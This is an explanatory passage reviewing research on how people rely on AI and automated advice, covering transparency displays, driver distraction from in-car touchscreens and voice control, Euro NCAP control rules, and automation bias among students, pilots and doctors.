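In the 17 experiments reviewed by van de Merwe and colleagues, transparency generally helped, though the results varied. Situation awareness improved in some of the nine experiments that measured it and stayed the same in others. The benefits were clearest when people judged an agent's proposals or supervised it and could intervene, and weaker when they only watched. Only two studies found that the extra information increased mental workload. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and some had as few as ten participants.

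The location of the information also mattered. In two of their nuclear experiments, Skraaning and Jamieson displayed the automation's activity next to the components it was controlling, and operators responded faster and found the work less demanding. In a third experiment, separate screens showed what a plant-wide agent was doing. Operators did not find the work harder, but they detected fewer irregularities in the plant and checked less. One plausible reason is that watching the agent drew their attention away from the plant.

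Transparency can require more effort without making people unhappy. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023), participants who had to keep track of more of the situation reported more effort but less frustration, and thought they had done better.

The most detailed evidence on accepting and rejecting advice comes from a series of experiments at the University of Western Australia. Participants chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission by comparing how soon each would arrive, how easily others could detect it and how much fuel it would use, and adjusting these scores for conditions such as rain. An automated "Recommender" proposed one of the vehicles. A fuller display added bar charts of the scores the Recommender had calculated and a symbol for each condition it had included. If the Recommender had left out rain, the rain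 symbol was missing, so a careful participant could find the mistake.

In the 2024 experiment, where the Recommender was right 75% of the time, the fuller display made participants accept correct advice more often. They also decided faster and reported less workload and more trust. But they didn't reject wrong advice any more often, even though the display contained the clues they needed. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the group's experiments and found the same pattern, along with a stronger general tendency to agree with the Recommender.

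Participants' judgment still improved. They did not simply agree more often with everything, since on average they rejected no less of the wrong advice. But the display did not help them catch more errors.

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested whether people would use the fuller display better if they could choose when to open it. Across two experiments, participants opened it on only 41% of missions, and their decisions were no more accurate than when the display was always on. In the second experiment, 21 of 88 participants never opened it. Another study from the university, *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), found that the fuller display improved accuracy only for people who were better at controlling their attention. A wearer who is walking, talking and listening to an agent has less attention to spare for a display than a student at a desk.

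One explanation for the missed errors is that a recommendation gives people a reason to stop checking the display. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* with 142 students, who chose vehicles both with and without a recommendation. Without one, they were better at telling whether the information on the display was accurate, but they chose the right vehicle less often and took longer. These results may not hold for a more or less accurate aid.

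More information can also make people worse at supervising an agent. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy while an agent suggested route changes. When participants had information about the current route only, seeing the agent's reasons made them less likely to accept its suggestions uncritically. Adding further, ambiguous information undid some of that benefit. In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and seeing the agent's reasons made little difference.

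### When the photographs and the specifications agree

A multimodal system can also show what each source of information suggests by itself. The glasses could report that the camera image suggested the desk lamp while the words suggested the floor lamp. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this information helps people recognize bad advice.

In one study, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. All of them had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none did it professionally. Each person judged 16 real listings with photographs, specifications and a price, and had to spend at least 20 seconds on each. Three car experts had decided the correct answers.

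The advice came from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. The team queried it three times for every listing: once with the photographs, once with the specifications, and once with both. The third answer was the overall advice. The team chose the listings so that this advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the photograph and specification verdicts agreed, which meant that agreement did not help predict whether the advice was right.

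Participants were split into four groups of 60. The first group saw only the overall verdict. The second also saw the two separate verdicts, and the third saw the overall verdict with a short explanation. The fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap, in points | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
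| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 | 61.8% |
| Plus separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 | 63.1% |
| Plus an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 | 63.9% |
| Plus separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 | 66.9% |

People made correct decisions most often with the richest display, but it barely improved their ability to tell good advice from bad. They followed right advice more often than wrong advice by about 12 percentage points with the simplest display and 13 with the richest. The richest display made them more likely to follow advice whether it was right or wrong, and the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%.

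They still made more correct decisions because the AI was right more often than they were. With advice that is right 75% of the time,

$$\text{correct decisions} = 0.75 \times \text{right advice followed} + 0.25 \times \text{wrong advice overridden}$$

For the richest display, this gives 0.75 × 77.4 + 0.25 × 35.4, or 66.9%. Someone who followed all of the AI's advice without looking at the cars would have been right 75% of the time. If the AI had been right only 40% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the richest display would have lowered the share of correct decisions from 53.4% to 52.2%.

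Each person saw only four cases of wrong advice, so the study could have missed a change of several points in the gap, in either direction. Explanations had a narrowly statistically significant effect on correct decisions, but the effect of the separate verdicts was not significant. There is stronger evidence that the separate verdicts made people follow more advice, both right and wrong.

Almost all of that effect came from listings where the two verdicts agreed. When people saw the agreement, they followed more of the right advice (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts disagreed, showing the disagreement changed almost nothing. People overrode 46.2% of the wrong advice without the separate verdicts and 46.7% with them.

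Mishra and colleagues suggest that people treated the matching verdicts as independent confirmation, although both came from the same model and could share its mistakes. QuickSet's speech and pen recognisers could correct each other because they tended to fail for different reasons. Two answers from one model offer less protection, and a user who sees two matching verdicts on a display can't tell whether they were reached independently.

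Another problem is that the display described the AI's reasoning without adding evidence about the car. In the vehicle experiments, a missing rain symbol could prove that the Recommender had made a mistake, and there the fuller display improved people's judgment somewhat. For the lamp order, a picture of the product beside the camera's picture of the lamp on the desk would probably help more than a sentence explaining the model's choice, because the wearer could compare the two pictures herself.

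Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, so that agreement can't reassure people without good reason. They also suggest explaining why the verdicts differ and what the conflict means for how reliable the advice is. In the experiment, each explanation covered only its own source, so participants had to work out for themselves why the photographs and the specifications led to different answers.

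They have not tested these proposals, all of which depend on disagreement being a sign of error. The experiment deliberately removed that connection, and participants never learned whether their decisions were right, so it can't show whether people would learn to use an informative warning. Hiding agreement may also work only for a while. Regular users would notice that the separate verdicts appear only when they conflict, and could come to read their absence as agreement.

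## What touchscreens, voice and mid-air gestures cost a driver's attention

A person who reads an agent's reasons on a display isn't watching where she is going. Cars provide the best evidence of how much this distracts people, because carmakers removed many physical controls, researchers measured how drivers coped, and some manufacturers are now putting the controls back.

Dashboard touchscreens date back to the 1980s, but modern cars have moved far more functions onto them (Haghani, *Yes, those big touchscreens in cars are dangerous*, 2026). Designers want a clean interior, and a screen costs less than developing, making and stocking buttons, according to the Swedish car magazine Vi Bilägare (*Physical buttons outperform touchscreens in new cars, test finds*, 2022). But drivers can't feel their way to a control on a screen, so they have to look (University of Washington, *Drivers struggle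 to multitask when using dashboard touch screens, study finds*, 2025).

### How researchers measure distraction

At 70 mph, a car travels about 63 metres in two seconds. Guidelines from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, therefore limit how long drivers should look away from the road while using an in-car device. At least 85% of a driver's glances away should last less than two seconds, the average glance should also be under two seconds, and the glances for one task should total less than 12 seconds. A device passes if at least 87.5% of the people tested meet all three limits.

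Researchers also measure lane position, either as the average distance from the centre or as the amount of weaving. Reaction time and the share of signals a driver misses can reveal distraction that an eye-tracking camera can't, because she may be looking at the road while thinking about how to phrase a request.

### Choosing a song by touch

In *Interacting with Android Auto and Apple CarPlay when driving*, Ramnath, Kinnear and colleagues (2020) used all these measures in a simulator at TRL, a British transport research company. Android Auto and CarPlay show simplified phone apps on the car's screen. Twenty people used each system, though one CarPlay user's data were incomplete. Everyone drove the same route three times, once using touch, once using voice and once with no extra task. Four times per drive, a red bar appeared above the road, and the driver had to pull the indicator stalk as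 fast as possible.

| Measure | System | No task | Voice | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time while choosing a song | Android Auto | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.3 s |
| | CarPlay | 1.2 s | 1.7 s | 1.8 s |
| Red bars missed in the whole drive | Android Auto | 3 of 80 | 5 of 80 | 14 of 80 |
| | CarPlay | 2 of 76 | 8 of 76 | 14 of 76 |
| Total time looking at the screen to choose a song | Android Auto | – | 4 s | 20 s |
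| | CarPlay | – | 7 s | 14 s |

At motorway speed, the slower reactions with touch would add 19 to 25 metres to the stopping distance. Drivers using touch slowed down a little, but they still weaved more while choosing music. They also underestimated how long they had looked away. CarPlay users guessed that they had looked away for 5 seconds while choosing a song, but it was actually 14.

The study became known for finding that touchscreens are worse than texting. Choosing a song by touch lengthened reaction times by 53 to 57%, while earlier TRL studies on the same route had found increases of 35% for texting, 46% for a hand-held call and 12% for driving at the legal alcohol limit. Ramnath and colleagues advise caution with this comparison because the signal and the required response differed between studies. Choosing a song also slowed reactions the most. At the other three red bars, reactions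 with touch were not significantly slower than with no task, perhaps because drivers had begun to expect the bar.

According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Apple CarPlay and Android Auto infotainment systems weaken reactions more than alcohol*, drivers took their eyes off the road for a total of up to 16 seconds, or more than 500 metres at 70 mph. This total was made up of many glances, which averaged under two seconds in every task. Touch failed the guidelines because drivers glanced away so many times.

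In *Touchscreens in Motion* (Shen, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the University of Washington and the Toyota Research Institute had 16 people tap circles on a tablet while driving in a simulator. The paper's summary reports a 41.9% increase in lane deviation, which matches the increase in the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results spread around the average. The average distance from the centreline rose less, from 36 to 41 centimetres, or about 14%.

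The same experiment shows why glance length can be a misleading measure of safety. On some drives, the driver also did a memory task, listening to a series of numbers and repeating the one heard two numbers earlier. With this extra mental load, the average glance away from the road fell from 1.2 to 0.9 seconds, and the share of glances longer than two seconds fell from 16% to 7%. But drivers kept to their lane no better than without the task and took 20% longer over each tap. Shen and colleagues warn against reading the shorter glances as safer driving.

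### Talking to the car instead

Voice control ranked worse than the controls in the middle of the dashboard in its largest road test, although multiple resource theory implies that it should help by leaving the eyes free. In that test, reported in *Visual and Cognitive Demands of Using In-Vehicle Infotainment Systems*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2017) studied 30 new cars for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US charity. They recruited 120 drivers, 24 of whom drove each car along a quiet residential road with a 25 mph limit.

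Every three to five seconds, either a device on the driver's collarbone buzzed or a light reflected in the windscreen changed colour, and she pressed a switch on her finger. Slow responses to the buzz indicated mental effort. Missed lights mostly indicated that she was looking elsewhere. To put different cars on one scale, the team compared each task with ordinary driving and with the memory task that Shen and colleagues later used:

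$$\text{mental demand} = \frac{T_{\text{task}} - T_{\text{driving}}}{T_{\text{memory}} - T_{\text{driving}}}$$

Here $T$ is the average response time to the buzz. If a driver takes 500 milliseconds when only driving, 700 during the memory task and 600 while tuning the radio, tuning the radio scores 0.5. For visual demand, the team had drivers find and touch the largest circle on a tablet.

Voice commands required less looking than the circle task, but they took 30 seconds on average, longer than any other method. The overall score also depends on time, with 24 seconds as the neutral point. If the adjustment is proportional, a voice command with a demand of 0.8 that lasts 30 seconds scores 0.8 × 30/24 = 1.0, while a screen task with a demand of 0.9 that lasts 20 seconds scores 0.75. The ranking therefore depends partly on a judgment that a long, mild distraction can be worse than a short,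 intense one. That is reasonable, since a hazard can appear at any moment, but someone who cares most about keeping drivers' eyes on the road would rank voice higher.

The road test also grouped touchscreens with the physical buttons around them, so it can't show that touchscreens are better than voice. Haghani cites a meta-analysis of 43 studies in which drivers did slightly better with voice than with controls they had to look at and touch, but worse than with no extra task. This fits the TRL results, in which CarPlay users who asked for directions by voice took 1.5 seconds to react to the red bar, compared with 1.0 when they were only driving. Voice assistants have improved a lot since 2017, and one that understands a request the first time should shorten the 30 seconds, though it won't reduce the effort of deciding what to say.

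None of these experiments tested whether drivers notice when the car has chosen the wrong destination. In a car, looking at the screen less counts as an improvement because the danger is on the road. When glasses order a lamp, the danger is a wrong order, which the wearer would catch by looking at the display. A voice assistant could do well on every measure of distraction and still lead people to accept bad advice.

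### Controls that drivers can feel

Vi Bilägare tested 11 new cars and a 2005 Volvo V70, which had no touchscreen, at an airfield. After having time to learn each car, drivers did four tasks at 110 km/h, such as finding a particular radio station and resetting the trip computer. The tasks took 10 seconds in the Volvo, which travelled 306 metres in that time. The median for the new cars was 25 seconds, and the slowest, the MG Marvel R, took 45 seconds and covered almost 1.4 kilometres.

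The magazine timed the tasks but not how long drivers looked away from the road, and the cars differed in many ways besides their buttons. In two new cars with touchscreens, the Dacia Sandero and the Volvo C40, the tasks took less than 14 seconds, which Vi Bilägare attributes to the cars having fewer features. A simple screen can therefore be nearly as quick as buttons. A touch-sensitive control can be worse than a screen. In the Volkswagen ID.3 and the Seat Leon, the touch-sensitive temperature controls had no lighting, so drivers could neither see nor feel them at night.

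Shen and colleagues found that in 63% of taps, the driver reached for the screen before looking at it. The driver's hand then often hovered until she looked, because a flat screen has nothing for the fingers to find. With a knob, she could have finished the task by touch, which helps explain why feeling a control matters. Neither this experiment nor the TRL study included a knob for comparison, so the evidence for how much screens distract drivers is stronger than the evidence for how much of that distraction a knob would remove.

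A control that drivers can find by touch can still demand their attention. *Safety regulator tells carmakers to reduce reliance on touchscreens* quotes a Mazda engineer who found that drivers reaching for a touchscreen unintentionally turned the steering wheel and drifted in their lane. Mazda replaced touch control with a click-wheel between the front seats. But in the AAA test, controls in that position, mostly dials and writing pads, were the most demanding. This is probably because a dial that scrolls through a menu does something different each time, so the driver has to look at the screen. She can use a control without looking if she can find it by touch and it always does the same thing, like a volume knob.

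### What Euro NCAP rewards

Euro NCAP, the European body that gives new cars safety ratings of up to five stars, began assessing driver controls in January 2026. People often describe the new rules as a ban on touchscreens. Euro NCAP's *Driver Engagement Protocol* (2025) contains no such ban. It lists which kind of control earns points for each function:

| Functions | Controls that earn points |
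|---|---|
| Indicators, gear selector, horn, hazard lights, emergency call, manual wipers, full beam, setting the cruise control speed | Physical only |
| Front demister, fog lights, door mirrors, temperature, volume, answering a call | Physical, or a touch control that is always accessible |
| Low beam, rear demister, seat heating, air recirculation | Also a touchscreen menu of at most two steps |
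| Choosing a station or song by name, calling a contact, entering a destination | Voice, with a dedicated button and an alternative to speaking |

In this protocol, a physical control is one that moves, that drivers can find by touch with little or no looking, and that they can feel working. Touchscreen buttons must generally be at least 10 by 10 millimetres, with 4 millimetres between them.

Controls are worth 5 of the 30 points for driver engagement, split evenly between driving functions and comfort and entertainment. The other 25 go to systems that monitor the driver, for instance by detecting when glances away from the road total 10 seconds within half a minute. Choosing a song by touch on Android Auto takes 20 seconds of looking at the screen, so it could well set off such a system.

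A car earns the points for a group of functions only if every function in the group passes. A car with its gear selector only on the touchscreen would lose the full point for basic driving controls, even if its horn passed. But a car that met none of the requirements for physical controls would lose just 2.5 of the 30 points, and it could still earn nearly all the comfort points without any physical buttons.

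Euro NCAP's protocol awards points for physical controls but doesn't require them, so a car missing a button loses its fifth star only if the lost points put it below the threshold. Haghani goes further, writing that physical controls will be required for the highest rating. The rules aren't law, but Haghani reports that Volkswagen and Hyundai are already bringing buttons back.

Under Euro NCAP's *General Vehicle Controls Test Procedure* (2025), the laboratory works through a checklist, normally with the car stationary. If a function has several controls, only the best one counts, so a manufacturer can add a button and keep the touchscreen version. The procedure is cheap and easy to repeat, but testers do not measure whether drivers in a particular car look away from the road less.

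### Gestures in the air

A mid-air gesture, such as turning a finger to raise the volume, spares the driver from aiming at a small target, but it gives her no edge to find and no click to feel. If she isn't sure the car registered the gesture, she will still look at the screen to check. A sound can confirm the command, as can focused ultrasound that presses lightly on her bare palm, but both come after the gesture, whereas the edge of a knob guides the hand beforehand. People also move their hands when they talk to passengers, so they can trigger a command by accident, as they can with a gesture-control wristband.

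Euro NCAP's checklist has categories for physical, touch and voice controls but none for mid-air gestures. A carmaker can offer gestures as an extra, but they probably wouldn't earn points on their own.

The comparison changes for people who can't see the screen. *Autonomous is Not Enough* describes a study of what 23 blind and visually impaired people would want from a fully self-driving car. They strongly supported being able to control the car across a range of driving tasks, which could include changing the route or pulling over in an emergency. The researchers then designed a system that combined mid-air gestures with sound and vibration to provide this control. All the participants completed the test scenarios and rated the system easy to use.

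Because the car does the driving, the passenger's attention to the road doesn't matter here. A false activation that made the car pull over on a fast road would be a more serious risk, and the completed scenarios don't show how often that would happen over months of use. Still, gestures didn't deprive these passengers of anything, since a self-driving car with only a flat touchscreen would leave a blind person travelling alone with no easy way to tell it to stop.

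## Overreliance and automation bias: how they are measured and what the experiments found

To find out whether people catch mistakes such as a wrong destination, researchers need to know which of the machine's suggestions were wrong and what people did with each one.

### Why accuracy isn't enough

Overreliance is measured as the share of wrong advice that a person follows, and underreliance as the share of right advice that a person rejects. Many studies report a simpler measure, accuracy, which is the share of final decisions that were right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI, and 16 of them reported accuracy. But people who behave very differently can have the same accuracy. Suppose three people each make 100 yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right 80 times and wrong 20 times.

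| | Follows everything | Checks now and then | Checks carefully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 80 of 80 | 72 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Underreliance | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Overreliance | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Correct decisions if the AI were right only half the time | 50% | 65% | 80% |

All three are 80% accurate, but the first person adds nothing to what the AI does alone. If the AI got worse, perhaps because of a faulty update, and everyone kept their habits, her accuracy would fall too, while the careful checker's would stay the same.

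A person can also agree with an AI's wrong answer without being misled by it, if she would have made the same mistake on her own. This is one reason 20 of the 22 studies asked for the person's own answer before showing the advice. Researchers can then calculate the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. A high switch rate is good when the AI is right and bad when it is wrong, so Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, separate these cases and count overreliance and underreliance only among the initial disagreements.

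Other researchers divide by all cases of wrong advice, or even by all decisions, so a rate of 7% in one study can describe worse behaviour than 20% in another. Asking participants for their own answer first may also change the result, because it makes them think before they see the advice, which is a mild form of cognitive forcing. Someone wearing smart glasses usually gets the suggestion first, so she may rely on it more than the participants in these studies did.

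### Students and pilots in simulators

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested whether people watch their instruments less when a computer also monitors them. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail. Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a moving circle on target while they watched four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the right button. Half of them also had a computer that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

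The session contained 100 events. The computer failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the computer missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without one missed 3% of the same events. Students with the computer also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of those students followed all six.

Over all 100 events, the students with the computer averaged 88.7 correct responses, compared with 83.7 for those without it. According to the 1999 abstract, the students without the computer did better, but that is true only of the 12 events where the computer failed. The students with the computer gave about 6 fewer correct responses on those events and about 11 more on the 88 ordinary ones. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable computer, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed at about one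 event in five. This figure is rough, partly because the scoring accepted any response to the six silent events, even the wrong button.

Professional pilots made a similar mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that a real fire would also show on five other indicators. Nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer.

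A second person doesn't necessarily help. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students worked either alone or in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. The "co-pilots" also had multiplication problems to solve, so they couldn't watch the gauges all the time. Telling students that they must verify the computer's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one. Students who learned about the two kinds of error in advance followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.6 out of six instead of 3.8, but missed as many unannounced events. This makes sense, because people can check an instruction when it appears, but nothing prompts them to look for an event the computer doesn't announce.

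### Doctors given wrong advice

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's *Automation bias* (2012) reviewed 74 studies from medicine, aviation and other fields. Most research showed that decision support improved performance overall. But wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%, for example from 20% to about 25%.

One way to isolate the harm is to count the right answers that people abandon after seeing wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. A common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells to be reliable, so the team counted an estimate as right if it correctly placed the image above or below that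 threshold.

In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right the first time followed the AI to the wrong side. Those 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the share of wrong advice that misled an expert must be higher. In another 29 assessments, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one. By this count, following the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' estimates came closer to the truth on average. Without a time limit, their typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Hospitals could therefore draw different conclusions from the experiment, depending on whether they mainly want accurate percentages or the right decision about the test.

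Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 27% one day might well say 23% two weeks later, and the experiment had no second round without AI to measure how often that happens.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarized in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect among radiologists. Twenty-seven of them rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced ones, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. These figures don't measure how often AI misleads radiologists at work, because the researchers planted the errors, made them unusually frequent and gave correct suggestions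 first to build the readers' trust.

The newest trials use language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong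 advice may have been larger.

However, every doctor in this trial had access to AI. The wrong recommendations may have led some doctors to abandon a diagnosis they would have reached alone, which is automation bias, but others may only have lacked the good advice that helped the other group. Distinguishing these effects requires a group without AI or an answer given before the advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline, while right advice made a correct decision ten times as likely, presumably in terms of odds. If so, someone who would be right half the time alone would be right 91% of the time with good advice.

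A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The ratings came from three language models of different families, so they could add independent evidence. The result suggests that the problem was partly that doctors didn't know which recommendations to doubt.

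### Why people follow wrong advice

Trust in the AI is an obvious possible explanation for overreliance. Srinivasan and Thomason had doctors diagnose 30 cases each with a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time. After each case, the doctors learned the correct answer and reported how much they trusted the AI. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. The researchers did not assign trust at random, so something else, such as a doctor's confidence in her own skills, could have affected both trust and the acceptance of wrong diagnoses.

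Trust can't be the whole explanation, though. On average, the students in Skitka's first experiment believed that the computer announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They underestimated it and still relied on it for much of their monitoring. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. A person may rely on a system she doesn't especially trust because it saves her time.

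Another of Skitka's findings fits the effort-saving explanation. Students who agreed that the computer had let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. But they answered after the experiment, so some may have been explaining to themselves what they had already done.

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes this worse. Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second limit on half of the images. Wrong advice led the experts to change a right answer 19 times with the limit and 19 times without it. In those cases, their estimates were off by 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. Of the earlier studies they cite, some found that people relied on automation more when in a hurry, and others that they relied on it less.

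Anchoring is a further possibility. It means that the first number a person sees pulls her own estimate towards it. Researchers measure the pull as the weight of advice:

$$w = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

Here $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the person's final estimate. An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of the pathologists' answers, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate 0.55. With the time limit, the two weights were almost equal.

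A weight of 0.44 isn't necessarily a bias. If two estimates are independent and about equally good, a person should average them, as the glasses should when gaze and pointing are equally precise. In most studies of advice, people move only about 30% of the way towards the advice, which is too little. The better evidence for anchoring is that the pathologists still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, although less strongly.

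People sometimes check and still miss the mistake. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect, in which people opened the information that proved the computer wrong but still followed its advice. Neither trust nor laziness explains this very well, since these people had made the effort to look. A log showing that someone opened the right page therefore doesn't prove that she checked anything.

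Language models may add to several of these causes because they write fluently and confidently even when they are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that this fluency and confidence increase automation bias, but none of the studies it found tested this directly.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is partly a choice. A person can do the task herself, check the AI's answer or just accept it. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. People weigh the effort against the risk, perhaps without being aware of it, and check the answer when that takes sufficiently less effort than doing the task.

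The team tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the right exit from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was wrong in a fifth of the mazes. Some people also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

Highlighting the route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where solving was slow and checking was still fairly quick. It made no difference in mazes of 10 by 10 squares, because people could solve the maze almost as easily as check the route. The team had also expected an effect in medium mazes but found none. When the explanation was a written list of steps ("left, left, up" and so on), people had to follow it with a finger or in their heads, and overreliance was as high as with no explanation. In another experiment, people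 followed wrong advice less often when they could earn more money for a correct answer, which suggests that overreliance is not just a reflex.

The same reasoning gives a rule for when a check is worthwhile. Let $q$ be the chance that the advice is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check would reveal it, $L$ the loss from an undetected mistake and $c$ the cost of checking. Checking pays when

$$q \, d \, L > c$$

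Suppose that 5% of the lamp orders are wrong, that looking at a picture of the product would reveal 80% of the mistakes, and that returning a lamp takes 20 minutes. A check then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,200 seconds, or 48 seconds. The wearer should glance at a picture on the lens, but she shouldn't spend a minute getting out her phone and finding the order. If only 1% of orders are wrong, a check saves less than 10 seconds on average.

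Removing the screen can therefore increase overreliance even if the wearer trusts the glasses no more than before, because checking now takes more effort. A more accurate AI also gives people less reason to check, so they will catch a smaller share of its remaining mistakes. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes this second effect in real automation. But the maze experiments show only that people respond to effort and reward, not that they judge them correctly. A wearer who has never received a wrong lamp, for example, has little idea what $q$ is.

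### Why explanations often backfire

Most earlier experiments had found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, when people and the AI were about equally good at a task, explanations made people accept more of its advice, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, people did worse than they would have without it. The used-car buyers fit this pattern, since they accepted more of GPT-5.1's wrong advice when they saw its reasons.

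The cost-benefit account explains some of these failures. If the task is to answer a question about a text and the AI's explanation is a paragraph about that text, checking the paragraph takes about as much reading as answering the question. People then skip the check, and a well-written paragraph may make them feel more comfortable doing so. Written directions in the maze took just as much effort to check, but they didn't raise overreliance above the level with no explanation, so the mere presence of an explanation doesn't always reassure people.

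The highlighted maze route was also an unusually good explanation because it showed the complete argument for the answer, with a visible flaw whenever the answer was wrong. A language model can give a sensible-sounding reason for a wrong diagnosis, and a doctor may need to order a test to find the flaw. Such explanations are more like the written directions than the highlighted route. They may be even harder to check, since a reader who followed the written directions step by step would have found an error on reaching a wall in the maze.

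### When following the machine is right

People also reject good advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called the tendency to ignore an algorithm's accurate recommendations, or to avoid using it, "algorithm aversion". Ibrahim and colleagues say its causes include seeing the system make mistakes and overestimating one's own ability. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study of doctors, underreliance was much more common than overreliance. The doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses when their trust was low, and 40% even when it wasn't.

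Relying too little on AI can also lead to worse diagnoses. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial with 50 doctors. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports, doctors who could use a language model had a median score of 76%, and those with only the usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it missed most of its potential benefit. Written cases suit a language model better than patients who leave out symptoms, so the gap may be smaller in a clinic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial that found a modest improvement, and other work suggesting that training doctors to use AI increases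 the benefit.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found a broader version of this problem. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better alone and to worsen them when the AI was. Matching the better of the two is a demanding standard, because people don't always know in advance which one that is, but the findings mean that a human check can lower accuracy.

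A little algebra shows why. If an AI is right a share $a$ of the time, and a person has underreliance $u$ and overreliance $o$, then for yes-or-no decisions she beats the strategy of following everything only if

$$(1-a)(1-o) > a\,u$$

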